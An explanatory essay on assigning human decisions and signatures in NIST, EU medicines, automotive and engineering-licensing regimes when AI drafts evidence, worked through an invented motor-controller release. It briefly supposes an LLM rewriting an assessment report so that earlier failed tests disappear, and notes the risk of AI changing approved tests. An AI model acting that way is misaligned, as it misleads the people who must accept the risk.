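The US government draws an unusually clear line between preparing a decision about a computer system and making it. The *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published in 2018 by the US standards agency NIST, gives the decision to a senior manager called the authorising official. This official reviews the evidence about the system's security and privacy, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is, signs the authorisation to operate. The official usually controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports, and so can often pay for a further safeguard instead of accepting the risk.

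A designated representative can analyse the risk, plan the response and do nearly everything else for the authorising official. But accepting the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization", and the representative may not sign. In federal agencies, only government personnel can be authorising officials, which excludes both contractors and AI systems. According to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the matching NIST security control, agencies must assign a senior official for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

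NIST encourages agencies to automate the preparation. A tool may assemble the evidence and even generate the assessment reports. The official remains "responsible and accountable for explicitly understanding and accepting the risk" for as long as the system runs under continuous monitoring. The same part of the framework mentions an "automated authorization decision", but this does not give software permission to decide. An official who lets a tool renew the authorisation without looking at it has not explicitly understood and accepted the risk.

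This arrangement is slow. *Outpaced*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the authorisation process a major barrier to delivering secure systems to the US military quickly. The Pentagon is also trying to build software faster with AI, and its new guidance on AI-assisted development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

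Faster drafting can leave less time for each decision. Suppose an official has 40 hours a month for review and receives four packages of evidence, which allows ten hours for each. If AI helps the teams submit 20 packages a month, the official has two hours for each. The agency could appoint more officials or limit how many packages one person may approve. Otherwise, the official will review each package less thoroughly before signing it.

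### The Qualified Person

The EU has a similar rule for medicines. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, requires a Qualified Person to certify each batch before the company may sell it. The company that holds the marketing authorisation is ultimately responsible for the medicine over its lifetime, while the Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that each batch was made and checked correctly.

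Under the European Commission's *Chapter 2* (2013), Qualified Persons may delegate their responsibilities only to other Qualified Persons. But Annex 16 lists 21 checks that trained staff or outside companies may carry out, including whether the test results meet the specification and whether investigations into problems are complete enough. Qualified Persons must personally ensure only that the company's licence permits the certification, that any extra national requirements are met, and that the register records the certification.

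The Qualified Person's own part is therefore mostly formal. Patients depend on the Qualified Person having good reason to trust everyone else's work, so Annex 16 requires "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The Qualified Person must also know the manufacturing steps in detail and be able to prove continuous training.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows how AI can weaken that reliance. The consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a company whose AI tool rated the risk of production deviations (departures from the approved process). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of ratings, it noticed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products,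 but this site did packaging, and the tool gave lower ratings when it did not find familiar words such as "sterile".

Reading each rating more carefully might not have helped. Approvers need to see patterns across many decisions, and somebody has to tell them when a tool is being used outside the conditions it was trained on. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

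*Annex 22*, a draft from the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, would bar LLMs from critical manufacturing uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that the LLM's output is suitable. A company would have to decide whether using an LLM to summarise deviations for the Qualified Person counts as critical. It probably should, because an omission could lead the Qualified Person to release a bad batch.

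The draft also covers simpler AI models that always give the same output for the same input. If a company tests such a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance "like any other manual process". It could do this by planting known errors and counting how many the approver catches, as it could for the reviewers of a hazard list.

The final text of Annex 22 may not keep the ban on LLMs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to its meeting summary (EMA, 2026). EMA said in *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop held in June and July 2026, that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing LLMs. It asked experts which safeguards would be needed, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.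 Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, and EMA had expected a final text by the end of the year.

The guidelines on the Qualified Person may need updating too. They cite a 2001 directive, and the EU has since reformed its medicines law, as EMA's *New EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025) describes.

### When the signature stands for a company

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software to appoint a clinical safety officer. Under its 2018 version, the officer must be a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management, and must approve the report that sets out the case for the software's clinical safety.

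In US aviation, a company that wants approval for a new type of aircraft must certify that the design meets the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it does. The FAA can appoint individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve technical data within their own field, so an engineer with authority over structures cannot approve software.

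The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, places responsibility on the manufacturer. From December 2027, when the Act's main duties start to apply, a manufacturer will have to draw up a declaration that a product, such as the wildfire monitor that Ikhwantri and colleagues studied, meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The model declaration has spaces for a name, job title and signature, but the person signs on the manufacturer's behalf, and the Act does not require them to have any particular qualification. The Act excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules.

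An executive could sign this declaration after an AI system had worked out that the product complied, and the form would be complete. A Qualified Person who relied on an AI system to certify a batch, without knowing how the company made it, would breach the guidelines even if the batch had no defects. Other duties fall on an organization rather than a named person. For example, British law requires the employer to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the employer then has to choose who makes each decision.

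| Decision | Person | Qualification required | What others may do | Does the rule mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a car part for production (ISO 26262) | Those responsible for the release | None in the release requirements | Prepare the evidence and the document | No |
| Operate a US federal computer system (NIST) | Authorising official | Senior government official with authority to accept the risk | Everything except the decision and signature | Only automated tools |
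| Certify a batch of medicine (EU) | Qualified Person | Qualifications set by law, and detailed knowledge of the process | 21 listed checks; only another Qualified Person may certify | No, but draft Annex 22 would restrict it |
| Approve the safety case for health software (England) | Clinical safety officer | Registered clinician with knowledge of risk management | Prepare the documents | No |
| Approve technical data for an aircraft (US) | FAA or its designated engineer | FAA appointment for a particular field | Prepare the data | No |
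| Declare that a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Signatory for the manufacturer | None | Prepare the declaration and its evidence | Only AI inside products |

Naming a signatory is useful even when no qualification is required, because investigators know whom to ask. According to Annex 16, one purpose of controlling batch release is to make the Qualified Persons involved and their records easy to identify if a batch turns out to be defective. But knowing who signed does little to prevent the defect. The rules that also require expertise, authority and knowledge of the particular product are more likely to prevent it.

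### One release of the motor controller

In this invented example, a supplier has finished the patch that makes the inverter controller check the sender of every torque command. The release record combines the entries that ISO 26262 requires with parts of NIST's process, which covers the conditions and withdrawal of approval in more detail.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Motor controller, software 4.2.1, hardware revision C, calibration set 17 |
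| Evidence | Safety case, HARA, TARA, test reports, independent review reports |
| Open issue | In 3 of 40,000 cold starts, the sender check was late and the motor lost power for a moment. |
| Assumption passed to the carmaker | Other vehicle systems send correct torque requests. |
| Independent assessment | Acceptance recommended, with conditions |
| Decision | Produce 500 units for delivery to the carmaker |
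| Conditions | Log every late check; report weekly; permission ends after six months |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Loss of power while driving, a published attack on a similar controller, or a lapse in monitoring |
| Responsible person | Name, signature and date |

An LLM can collect the documents for the evidence pack, check that they all refer to software 4.2.1 and draft the summary. It should link every statement in the summary to its source, and the pack should record which parts AI drafted and who searched for hazards without AI. The person who signs should read some of the original evidence, particularly the assumptions and the failed tests, because a summary can easily omit these.

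If the carmaker sold 100,000 cars and each made 20 cold starts a year, three late checks in every 40,000 cold starts would cause about 150 losses of power a year. An LLM can do this calculation and find out where the cars would be when they lost power. The supplier's manager has to decide whether to delay the patch, which would leave cars open to forged commands, or release it and accept some losses of power until engineers fix the late checks.

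Under NIST's framework, when a team fixes a problem, the assessors add the new result to the report but leave the original finding in place. If an LLM rewrote the report to describe only the current state, the manager would not learn that the sender check had failed four tests before it passed the fifth, which is a reason to doubt that pass. A problem that the manager accepts instead of fixing also stays in the report, and somebody has to monitor whether the risk changes.

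An assessor from outside the project examines the work and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. In this example, the assessor notices that nobody has tested the controller with wrong torque requests from the cruise control. The supplier cannot settle this because it does not make the cruise control. It passes the assumption to the carmaker in writing, and the carmaker must test it before allowing the car on public roads.

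Under NIST's comparable arrangement for shared computer systems, an agency can reuse another agency's evidence, but its own official must still accept the risk of using the system. The carmaker should likewise treat the supplier's signature as evidence about the controller and make its own decision about the car.

**The decision and its conditions.** The manager may release the product, refuse, or release it with limits. NIST's examples of limits include a short period of operation, fewer users, extra logging and switching off some functions. Here the manager limits the release to 500 units so fewer people are exposed while engineers work on the delay.

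This condition reduces harm but produces little evidence. At 20 cold starts each, 500 cars would make 10,000 cold starts in a year, with 0.75 losses of power expected. The chance of none is e^−0.75, or about 47%, so a first winter without one would be a poor reason to approve the other 99,500 cars. The manager should ask for a repair and a new test, and write this into the conditions so that the permission does not extend to full production by default.

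**Withdrawal.** Under NIST's framework, an official can withdraw an authorisation if somebody breaks its conditions, for example by letting the monitoring lapse. If an official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, all activity stops. A supplier can stop delivering controllers the same day, but nobody can safely switch off 500 cars that may be on a motorway. The carmaker needs a withdrawal plan before it sells the first car, such as a tested way to return to the old software. An AI system can monitor the logs and raise the alarm. It could also stop further deliveries automatically, since a false alarm would cost only money. A person should decide about the cars already in use, because either leaving the patch in place or removing it could hurt somebody.

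### Can an AI be the independent reviewer?

ISO 26262 defines independence by a person's place in the organisation. For an ASIL D product such as the motor controller, the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, in management, resources and authority to release the product. The standard requires the same level of independence for the review of every HARA, even one that rates every hazard QM. This is sensible because a wrong QM rating removes a hazard from most later checks.

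The medicines rules similarly require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, and the company's organisation chart to show the Qualified Person's position. These rules are meant to protect reviewers from pressure by people who want the product to ship. An assessor whose bonus depends on the launch date may be less willing to object.

An AI reviewer has no bonus or career to lose, which is a real advantage. But the project manager may choose the model, write its instructions, select the documents it reads and decide what happens to its findings. The manager can also run it again. Suppose an AI reviewer objects to a serious flaw in 80% of runs. If the manager runs it once, the flaw has a 20% chance of passing. If the manager runs it up to five times and keeps the first favourable report, and the runs are independent, the chance is:

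1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Real runs would often repeat the same answer, so the figure would usually be lower. But a human assessor who had already objected would remember the objection and want to know what had changed. An AI reviewer offers the same protection only if someone outside the project controls its settings and keeps the results of every run.

Independence also requires the authority to enforce an objection. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the US Congress passed a law in 2020 that strengthened this authority for employees of aircraft makers who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. The law prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with that work. An AI reviewer can block a release only if somebody connects its verdict to the release system, and whoever can disconnect it has final authority over the release.

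Draft Annex 22 also bases independence on what employees have seen. Those who have seen an AI model's test data should not help train it. If the company is too small to separate these roles, they may help only when working with a colleague who has not seen the data. By the same reasoning, an LLM that drafted the hazard list should not also review it.

Under the existing rules, an AI cannot replace the independent assessor. NIST lets tools generate the assessment report but defines an assessor as an individual, group or organisation. The assessor can use AI to read more of the evidence, and should rely on it more as it gets better at finding flaws. But a more accurate AI would still not be independent if the project team could ignore its findings or rerun it.

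A regulator could solve much of this problem by running an AI reviewer on its own computers, choosing the evidence itself and blocking any release that failed. This reviewer might be harder for a carmaker to influence than an assessor the carmaker pays. The regulator would still need somebody to hear appeals and answer for releases it wrongly blocked or allowed.

### Releasing an AI model

Companies that develop AI models decide whether their own products are safe enough to release, largely under policies they wrote. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts the remaining risk, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether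 the safeguards are sufficient. Companies revise these policies, so later versions may assign the decision differently.

Both policies identify who decides, but OpenAI's lets the chief executive delegate the acceptance of risk, which a US authorising official may not do. The chief executive also has to weigh the risk to the public against the company's need to keep up with its competitors. A carmaker's managers face similar pressure but must also satisfy vehicle approval rules that the company did not write. Outsiders could more easily judge an AI developer's releases if each came with a public record like the one for the motor controller, listing the open issues, the conditions and the person who accepted the risk.

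## Assigning responsibility when AI did part of the work

People who sign for a product have always relied on other people's work. When AI did part of the work, they have no colleague to question about that part. The American ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) shows how one profession handles this. In it, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) judged an engineer who used AI for two parts of one job and checked them very differently.

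### One engineer, two reviews

A client had hired the engineer to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer knew the site well but was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired.

For the report, the engineer gave the client's information to an AI program and refined the result with a few prompts. The engineer then checked key facts against journal articles and searched online for copied phrases. For the plans and specifications, the engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, briefly reviewed the result and adapted it to the site. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

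In the United States, a licensed engineer certifies a document by putting a personal seal on it, as the engineer in this case had done.

| Issue | The board's finding |
|---|---|
| Report | Using AI was acceptable because the engineer was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but the report should have cited its technical sources. |
| Plans | Using the tool was not unethical in itself. Sealing the plans without proper control over the tool and its output was. |
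| Confidentiality | The engineer needed the client's permission before giving its private information to the AI program. |
| Disclosure | The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. |

The board's finding on confidentiality is sound, but it reasoned as if anything typed into an "open-source" AI program became public. Open-source means that anyone may inspect and reuse the program's code. A company can run such a program on its own computers without sending the client's information elsewhere. An engineer should ask where the data goes and who may keep it.

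The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. Its discussion says the engineer should have disclosed the use of AI under the profession's rule on giving credit, because AI shaped both documents so heavily. Its formal conclusion finds no such obligation and only advises engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. Contracts may settle the matter in practice. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), based on 21 interviews with engineering firms, clients, insurers and others, reports that some infrastructure owners are adding clauses on AI use and disclosure.

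### When checking comes too late

The board found that the engineer had not kept "responsible charge" of the plans. NSPE's *Responsible charge* defines this as active engagement in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing a prepared document without having been involved in its development does not count.

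This definition is a problem for any company that plans to have AI draft documents and a human sign them. Suppose an LLM produces the hazard list for the motor controller, and an engineer who has never seen the project reads every row, corrects three and signs. By NSPE's definition, she was not in responsible charge, however carefully she read, because she only reviewed a finished document.

The profession had a name for this long before LLMs. NSPE's *Responsible charge sealing drawings* uses the term "plan-stamping" and calls the practice unethical.

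However, the board did not apply its own definition strictly. The AI also wrote the first draft of the groundwater report and the engineer reviewed it afterwards, yet the board accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. One could conclude that a thorough final review is enough. The older Case 90-6 supports that conclusion. According to NSPE's *BER Case 20 02*, the board decided in that case that engineers could seal plans they had not prepared if the plans had been checked, because a stricter rule would set an impossible standard.

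A better explanation is that the engineer had watched the site for over a year, selected the information for the AI and steered the draft, as well as reviewing the report. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

For the motor controller, the engineer would have to choose the method of analysis, question the assumption about torque requests and search for hazards herself. She would also need to see intermediate results while she could still change the approach. The LLM might produce the same list as in the overnight example, but her signature would then certify her own judgement. Minnesota's rules similarly describe the signatory as the person whose professional skill and judgement "are embodied in the document".

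### What licensing boards ask for

NSPE, a professional society, cannot revoke a licence, but state licensing boards can. North Carolina's board applies the state's rule on responsible charge to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Engineers must control the data that goes into the tool, have authority to reject work in progress as well as the final product, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They must also keep records of inputs and outputs.

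The guidelines also require engineers to be able to reproduce the output without AI. A strict reading would rule out some of the most useful tools. Nobody could compare 21 million pairs of artefacts by hand, but an engineer can check any single link the tool proposes. Similarly, testers can confirm an attack path they would never have found themselves. A more workable reading is that engineers must be able to do the kind of work the tool does, so that they can recognise a bad result.

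Evans (2026) reminds the state's licensees in *Rules of Professional Conduct* that the engineer has to prove responsible charge if somebody complains. Notes on rejected drafts and changed instructions are much better proof than a clean final document.

Other states have not gone as far. In 2025, NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted a position that requires independent checks of AI output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes this position on to engineers but notes that the position is not law or rule in Idaho. Many states also exempt engineers at manufacturing companies from licensing, so these rules may not bind the people who design a motor controller. A carmaker could still adopt responsible charge as its own standard, since an engineer who joins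 at the end is no more able to find an overlooked hazard in a car than in a water system.

### Signatory, employer, tool supplier and assessor

After an accident, a licensing board asks whether the engineer behaved professionally, a criminal court may ask whether the employer did enough to prevent the danger, and a civil court asks who must compensate the victim. All three can find against somebody over the same accident, and no finding cancels another, so responsibility does not divide into shares that add up to 100%.

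The person who signs is responsible for the judgement that the signature certifies, and the employer is responsible for arrangements such as the schedule, the training and the choice of tool. The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees consistently said that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. Lawyers and insurers among them added that an AI error becomes a liability when somebody relies on it without reasonable care.

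An AI company that supplies a drafting tool usually knows nothing about the car. It can reasonably take responsibility for its claims about the tool, for protecting the customer's data and for giving notice when it changes the model. The carmaker should put these duties in the contract. NSPE proposes going further by applying the standards of licensed engineers to people who develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety. Those standards would be hard to apply to the developers of a general-purpose model not designed for engineering.

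The assessor is responsible for the quality and independence of the assessment, but not for the design. If the assessor overlooks a missing hazard, the engineers who left it out are still responsible for the hazard list.

### The employer's duty in Britain

Suppose a hazard list misses something that makes a prototype accelerate by itself, and a test driver on a British test track is injured as a result. Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the employer must ensure its employees' safety so far as is reasonably practicable. If the employer is prosecuted, section 40 requires it to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

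The Act sets goals without prescribing methods, so HSE says it applies whatever technology a company uses. Employers must assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. That would seem to include using an LLM to draft the hazard analysis for a test drive.

The company cannot defend itself in a criminal case by blaming the engineer who approved the list. Regulation 21 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* rules out that defence, whether the person at fault is an employee or a competent person appointed to help with safety.

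A court decision limits this rule. Two employees of the traffic management company HTM died when equipment they were moving touched overhead power cables. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains that the Court of Appeal allowed HTM to present evidence that it had trained and instructed them properly, because "reasonably practicable" is part of the duty itself and not a separate defence. The carmaker could therefore argue that it gave its engineer enough time, good training and a tested tool, but it would have trouble arguing this if it had halved the time for the analysis when it bought the tool.

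The company would probably do no better by blaming the AI. Two lawyers write in the British Safety Council's *The impact of AI on health and safety prosecutions and sentencing* that an AI system's failure to identify a foreseeable risk is unlikely to be a defence, though it might reduce the sentence, and that ignoring an AI system's warning could increase it. So a company that uses an LLM to check its hazard list also needs somebody to deal with what the LLM finds.

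It is less clear how far British law applies to the tool supplier. Section 6 of the Act places duties on those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records a question about whether these duties cover AI used to design such articles. The Act was written for machinery, so it is awkward to apply to an LLM that drafts a document about a machine.

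### Who pays under the EU Product Liability Directive

Suppose the finished car hits a pedestrian in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The pedestrian must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. The claim therefore doesn't depend on whether an engineer or an LLM left out the hazard.

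The carmaker is liable for the whole car, including the motor controller. If the controller itself was defective, its supplier is liable too, and the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either company. The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. This defence could help the supplier if the cruise control sent a wrong torque request, especially if the supplier had told the carmaker in writing that its controller assumed correct requests. The two companies can agree how to split the cost, but no contract can reduce what they owe the pedestrian.

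The Directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But an LLM that drafted a car's paperwork is not a component of the car, because it is neither integrated into the car nor connected to it, so drafting the paperwork does not by itself make the LLM's developer liable for the car. The pedestrian could argue that the LLM was a defective product that caused the crash. This would be hard to prove, because several people would have reviewed and used its output before the car reached the road.

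The Directive does not make independent assessors liable, and an employee who signs for the company does not become the manufacturer. National negligence laws still apply to both. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules.

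Two of the Directive's provisions affect how a company should use AI. If the pedestrian has a plausible case, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence. This could include prompts, AI drafts and the reasons for rejecting a hazard. If the carmaker fails to disclose evidence it has, the court presumes that the car was defective, and the carmaker has to prove otherwise. Deleting the records in advance would not reliably avoid this presumption. A court must also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if the pedestrian shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

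The other provision excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer can still update the software, knowledge gained well after the sale may also count. A flaw that no one could have found in 2027 may be easy to find with the AI tools of 2032, and a carmaker that stopped looking may then lose this defence.

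The Directive takes effect through national laws, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### Three reasons to keep a judgement human

There are three possible reasons to leave a decision to a person, and some will last longer than others. The one companies often give is that AI cannot be trusted with the decision.

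**AI does it worse.** This is the main reason to have engineers rate controllability today, given how poorly the models in *SAFARI* graded hazards. The reason applies only to particular models and tasks, and it lapses when AI becomes better. A company should then drop this reason, since keeping the worse judgement would make the car more dangerous. The comparison should include a person alone, AI alone, and a person using AI. In the trial on kidney diagnosis, GPT-5 alone did better than doctors who were using AI, so adding a person does not always help.

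**A rule requires it.** Some laws and standards reserve certain approvals for a person in a particular role. A company has to obey such a rule until it changes, even if an AI system would decide better. Rules do change, and in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the council's president asks how the profession would design engineering licences if it started today. The president suggests relying less on exams and more on evidence of decisions in real projects, while keeping public protection as the basis.

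**Someone must be able to answer for the decision.** That means explaining it to the people it affects, having the power to correct it and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. An AI system can produce an explanation, perhaps a very good one, but even a more accurate system could not lose a licence, pay a victim or stand trial.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the company pays compensation no matter who made the decision, so it can compensate for harm from an AI decision without involving any particular person. But the company still needs someone who can explain why the pedestrian was exposed to the risk and who can stop the sale of the next car. If every manager can truthfully say that the system decided, compensation becomes a routine business expense.

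This last reason does not require a person to choose every controllability rating. If AI eventually rates hazards better than engineers do, a manager can take responsibility for using its ratings, much as managers do when they rely on an outside test laboratory. The manager would need evidence that the AI works on this kind of car and a way to notice when it stops working. A person must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because that is a decision about what the company may do to other people.

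### The moral crumple zone

As AI produces more of the ratings and drafts, a person could be left only signing work they barely know. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

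The objection is serious for everything said so far about named people. A safety manager may have too little time for each AI-drafted package and a fixed launch date. After an accident, the company can produce the manager's signature, and the public can blame the manager while the people who set the schedule and bought the tool escape notice. North Carolina's rule that engineers must prove their own responsible charge could make this worse if the employer controls the records.

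British and EU law offer some protection, since regulation 21 stops an employer from using an employee's fault as a defence and the Directive makes the company pay. Neither saves the manager's career. Removing the name would not help much either, because then nobody would have a personal reason to object before the accident. A fairer remedy is to give the named person real control, which takes at least four things:

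- **Authority to refuse.** A refusal stops the release. If a superior overrules it, the superior signs instead, and the record includes the objection.
- **Time.** The company sets aside the hours before the draft arrives and limits how many packages one person may approve.
- **Competence.** The person could do this kind of analysis without the tool. In an earlier case, NSPE considered an advertisement for a CD-ROM which promised that an engineer who had never designed a highway could just click on "Highways". The board found it unethical to offer design services on that basis.
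- **Access to sources.** The person can open the original test reports, the prompts and the material the AI received, and can question the people who did the work.

Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar requirement. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code for general-purpose AI requires these developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

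Even with all four conditions, the manager may miss a hazard. Trained physicians with plenty of time still followed wrong AI advice. An investigator should therefore ask what a competent person could have found with the same time and evidence, not whether the approval turned out to be wrong. If a condition was missing, the investigator should look first at whoever withheld it.

Good records protect an honest signatory. People interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute generally advised firms to document engineering judgement, not every exchange with an AI tool, while North Carolina also asks for the tool's inputs and outputs. A company can satisfy both by having software log the exchanges automatically, so engineers only have to write down what they accepted, what they rejected and why.

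### When leaving AI out needs a reason

So far, engineers have had to justify using AI. Robin Bloomfield, a researcher on safety cases, expects that to change. He writes in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025) that they may in future have to justify not using it.

British law already provides a basis for requiring employers to use AI to look for hazards. As an invented example, suppose an extra AI search costs £5,000, including the engineers' time to review the results, and has a 1% chance of revealing a hazard that would otherwise kill one person. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the expected benefit is £20,000, four times the cost. An employer with a duty to take reasonable precautions could hardly call the search unreasonable. The ACEC Research Institute also warns firms that they may one day have to explain why they did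 not use an AI review.

The calculation assumes that the AI search adds to what engineers already do. If they search less carefully because they know the AI will follow, and become one percentage point more likely to miss such a hazard, the benefit disappears. Bloomfield lists reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks of asking AI for defeaters. In his trial, ChatGPT and Gemini proposed many defeaters for a project but missed the one he considered most important, although they found its general type.

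He also distinguishes producing a safety case from understanding the system. Sometimes a safety case is good because engineers struggled with it. A future duty to use AI should therefore cover extra searches and checks well before it covers writing the argument. The carmaker would then have to explain why it did not run the search, but it would still have no excuse for cancelling its engineers' own analysis.

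### An assignment for the motor controller

The table names one decision-maker for each task, and the company must guarantee that person the four conditions. "Performance" means AI currently does the task worse than a person, so the company should review that entry when better tools appear. "Rule" means a standard requires the person's role, and "answerability" means somebody has to answer for the choice.

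| Task | What AI may do | Who decides | Why a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose AI tools and settings | Run test cases | Supplier's engineering director | Answerability |
| Describe the system | Draft the text and list its assumptions | System engineer; carmaker for assumptions about the vehicle | Performance |
| Find hazards | Search separately, then help merge the lists | Lead safety engineer, who also decides when to stop | Performance, answerability |
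| Rate risk | Propose ratings after the engineers have made theirs | Lead safety engineer, with an independent review | Performance, rule |
| Analyse threats | Draft attack paths and flag outdated ratings | Lead security engineer | Performance |
| Link requirements to tests | Propose links and list gaps | Engineer who owns the requirement | Performance |
| Test | Write and run tests, without changing approved ones | Test engineer who did not write the software | Performance |
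| Argue safety | Draft the argument and raise doubts | Functional safety manager | Performance, answerability |
| Assess independently | Search the evidence for flaws | Assessor outside the project | Rule |
| Set limits on unwanted acceleration and accept the remaining risk | Calculate the effects of each option | Carmaker's executive for vehicle safety | Answerability |
| Release the controller | Assemble the evidence | Supplier's product manager | Rule, answerability |
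| Monitor and withdraw | Watch the logs and stop deliveries | Carmaker's head of product safety | Answerability |

The lead security engineer rates the threats, but the carmaker's executive decides whether to accept the risk of a possible attack, along with the other remaining risks. The executive also decides what to do when safety and security conflict, as they did over the patch that might cut the power.

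Several signatures are better than one here, provided each has a stated scope. Evans notes that in North Carolina, two or more professionals may certify the same work if each writes under the seal which subject they are responsible for. The motor controller's release record can likewise list what each signer is responsible for. A small supplier may assign several rows to one engineer, but that engineer cannot also be the independent assessor.

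Suppose a car then hits a pedestrian because the cruise control sent a wrong torque request. The carmaker owes compensation if the car was defective, regardless of what is in the table. Investigators can go to the person at the carmaker who accepted the assumption that all requests would be correct, and ask what she knew. If she had asked for a test and the project director had refused to pay for it, the record should name him as the person who made that decision.
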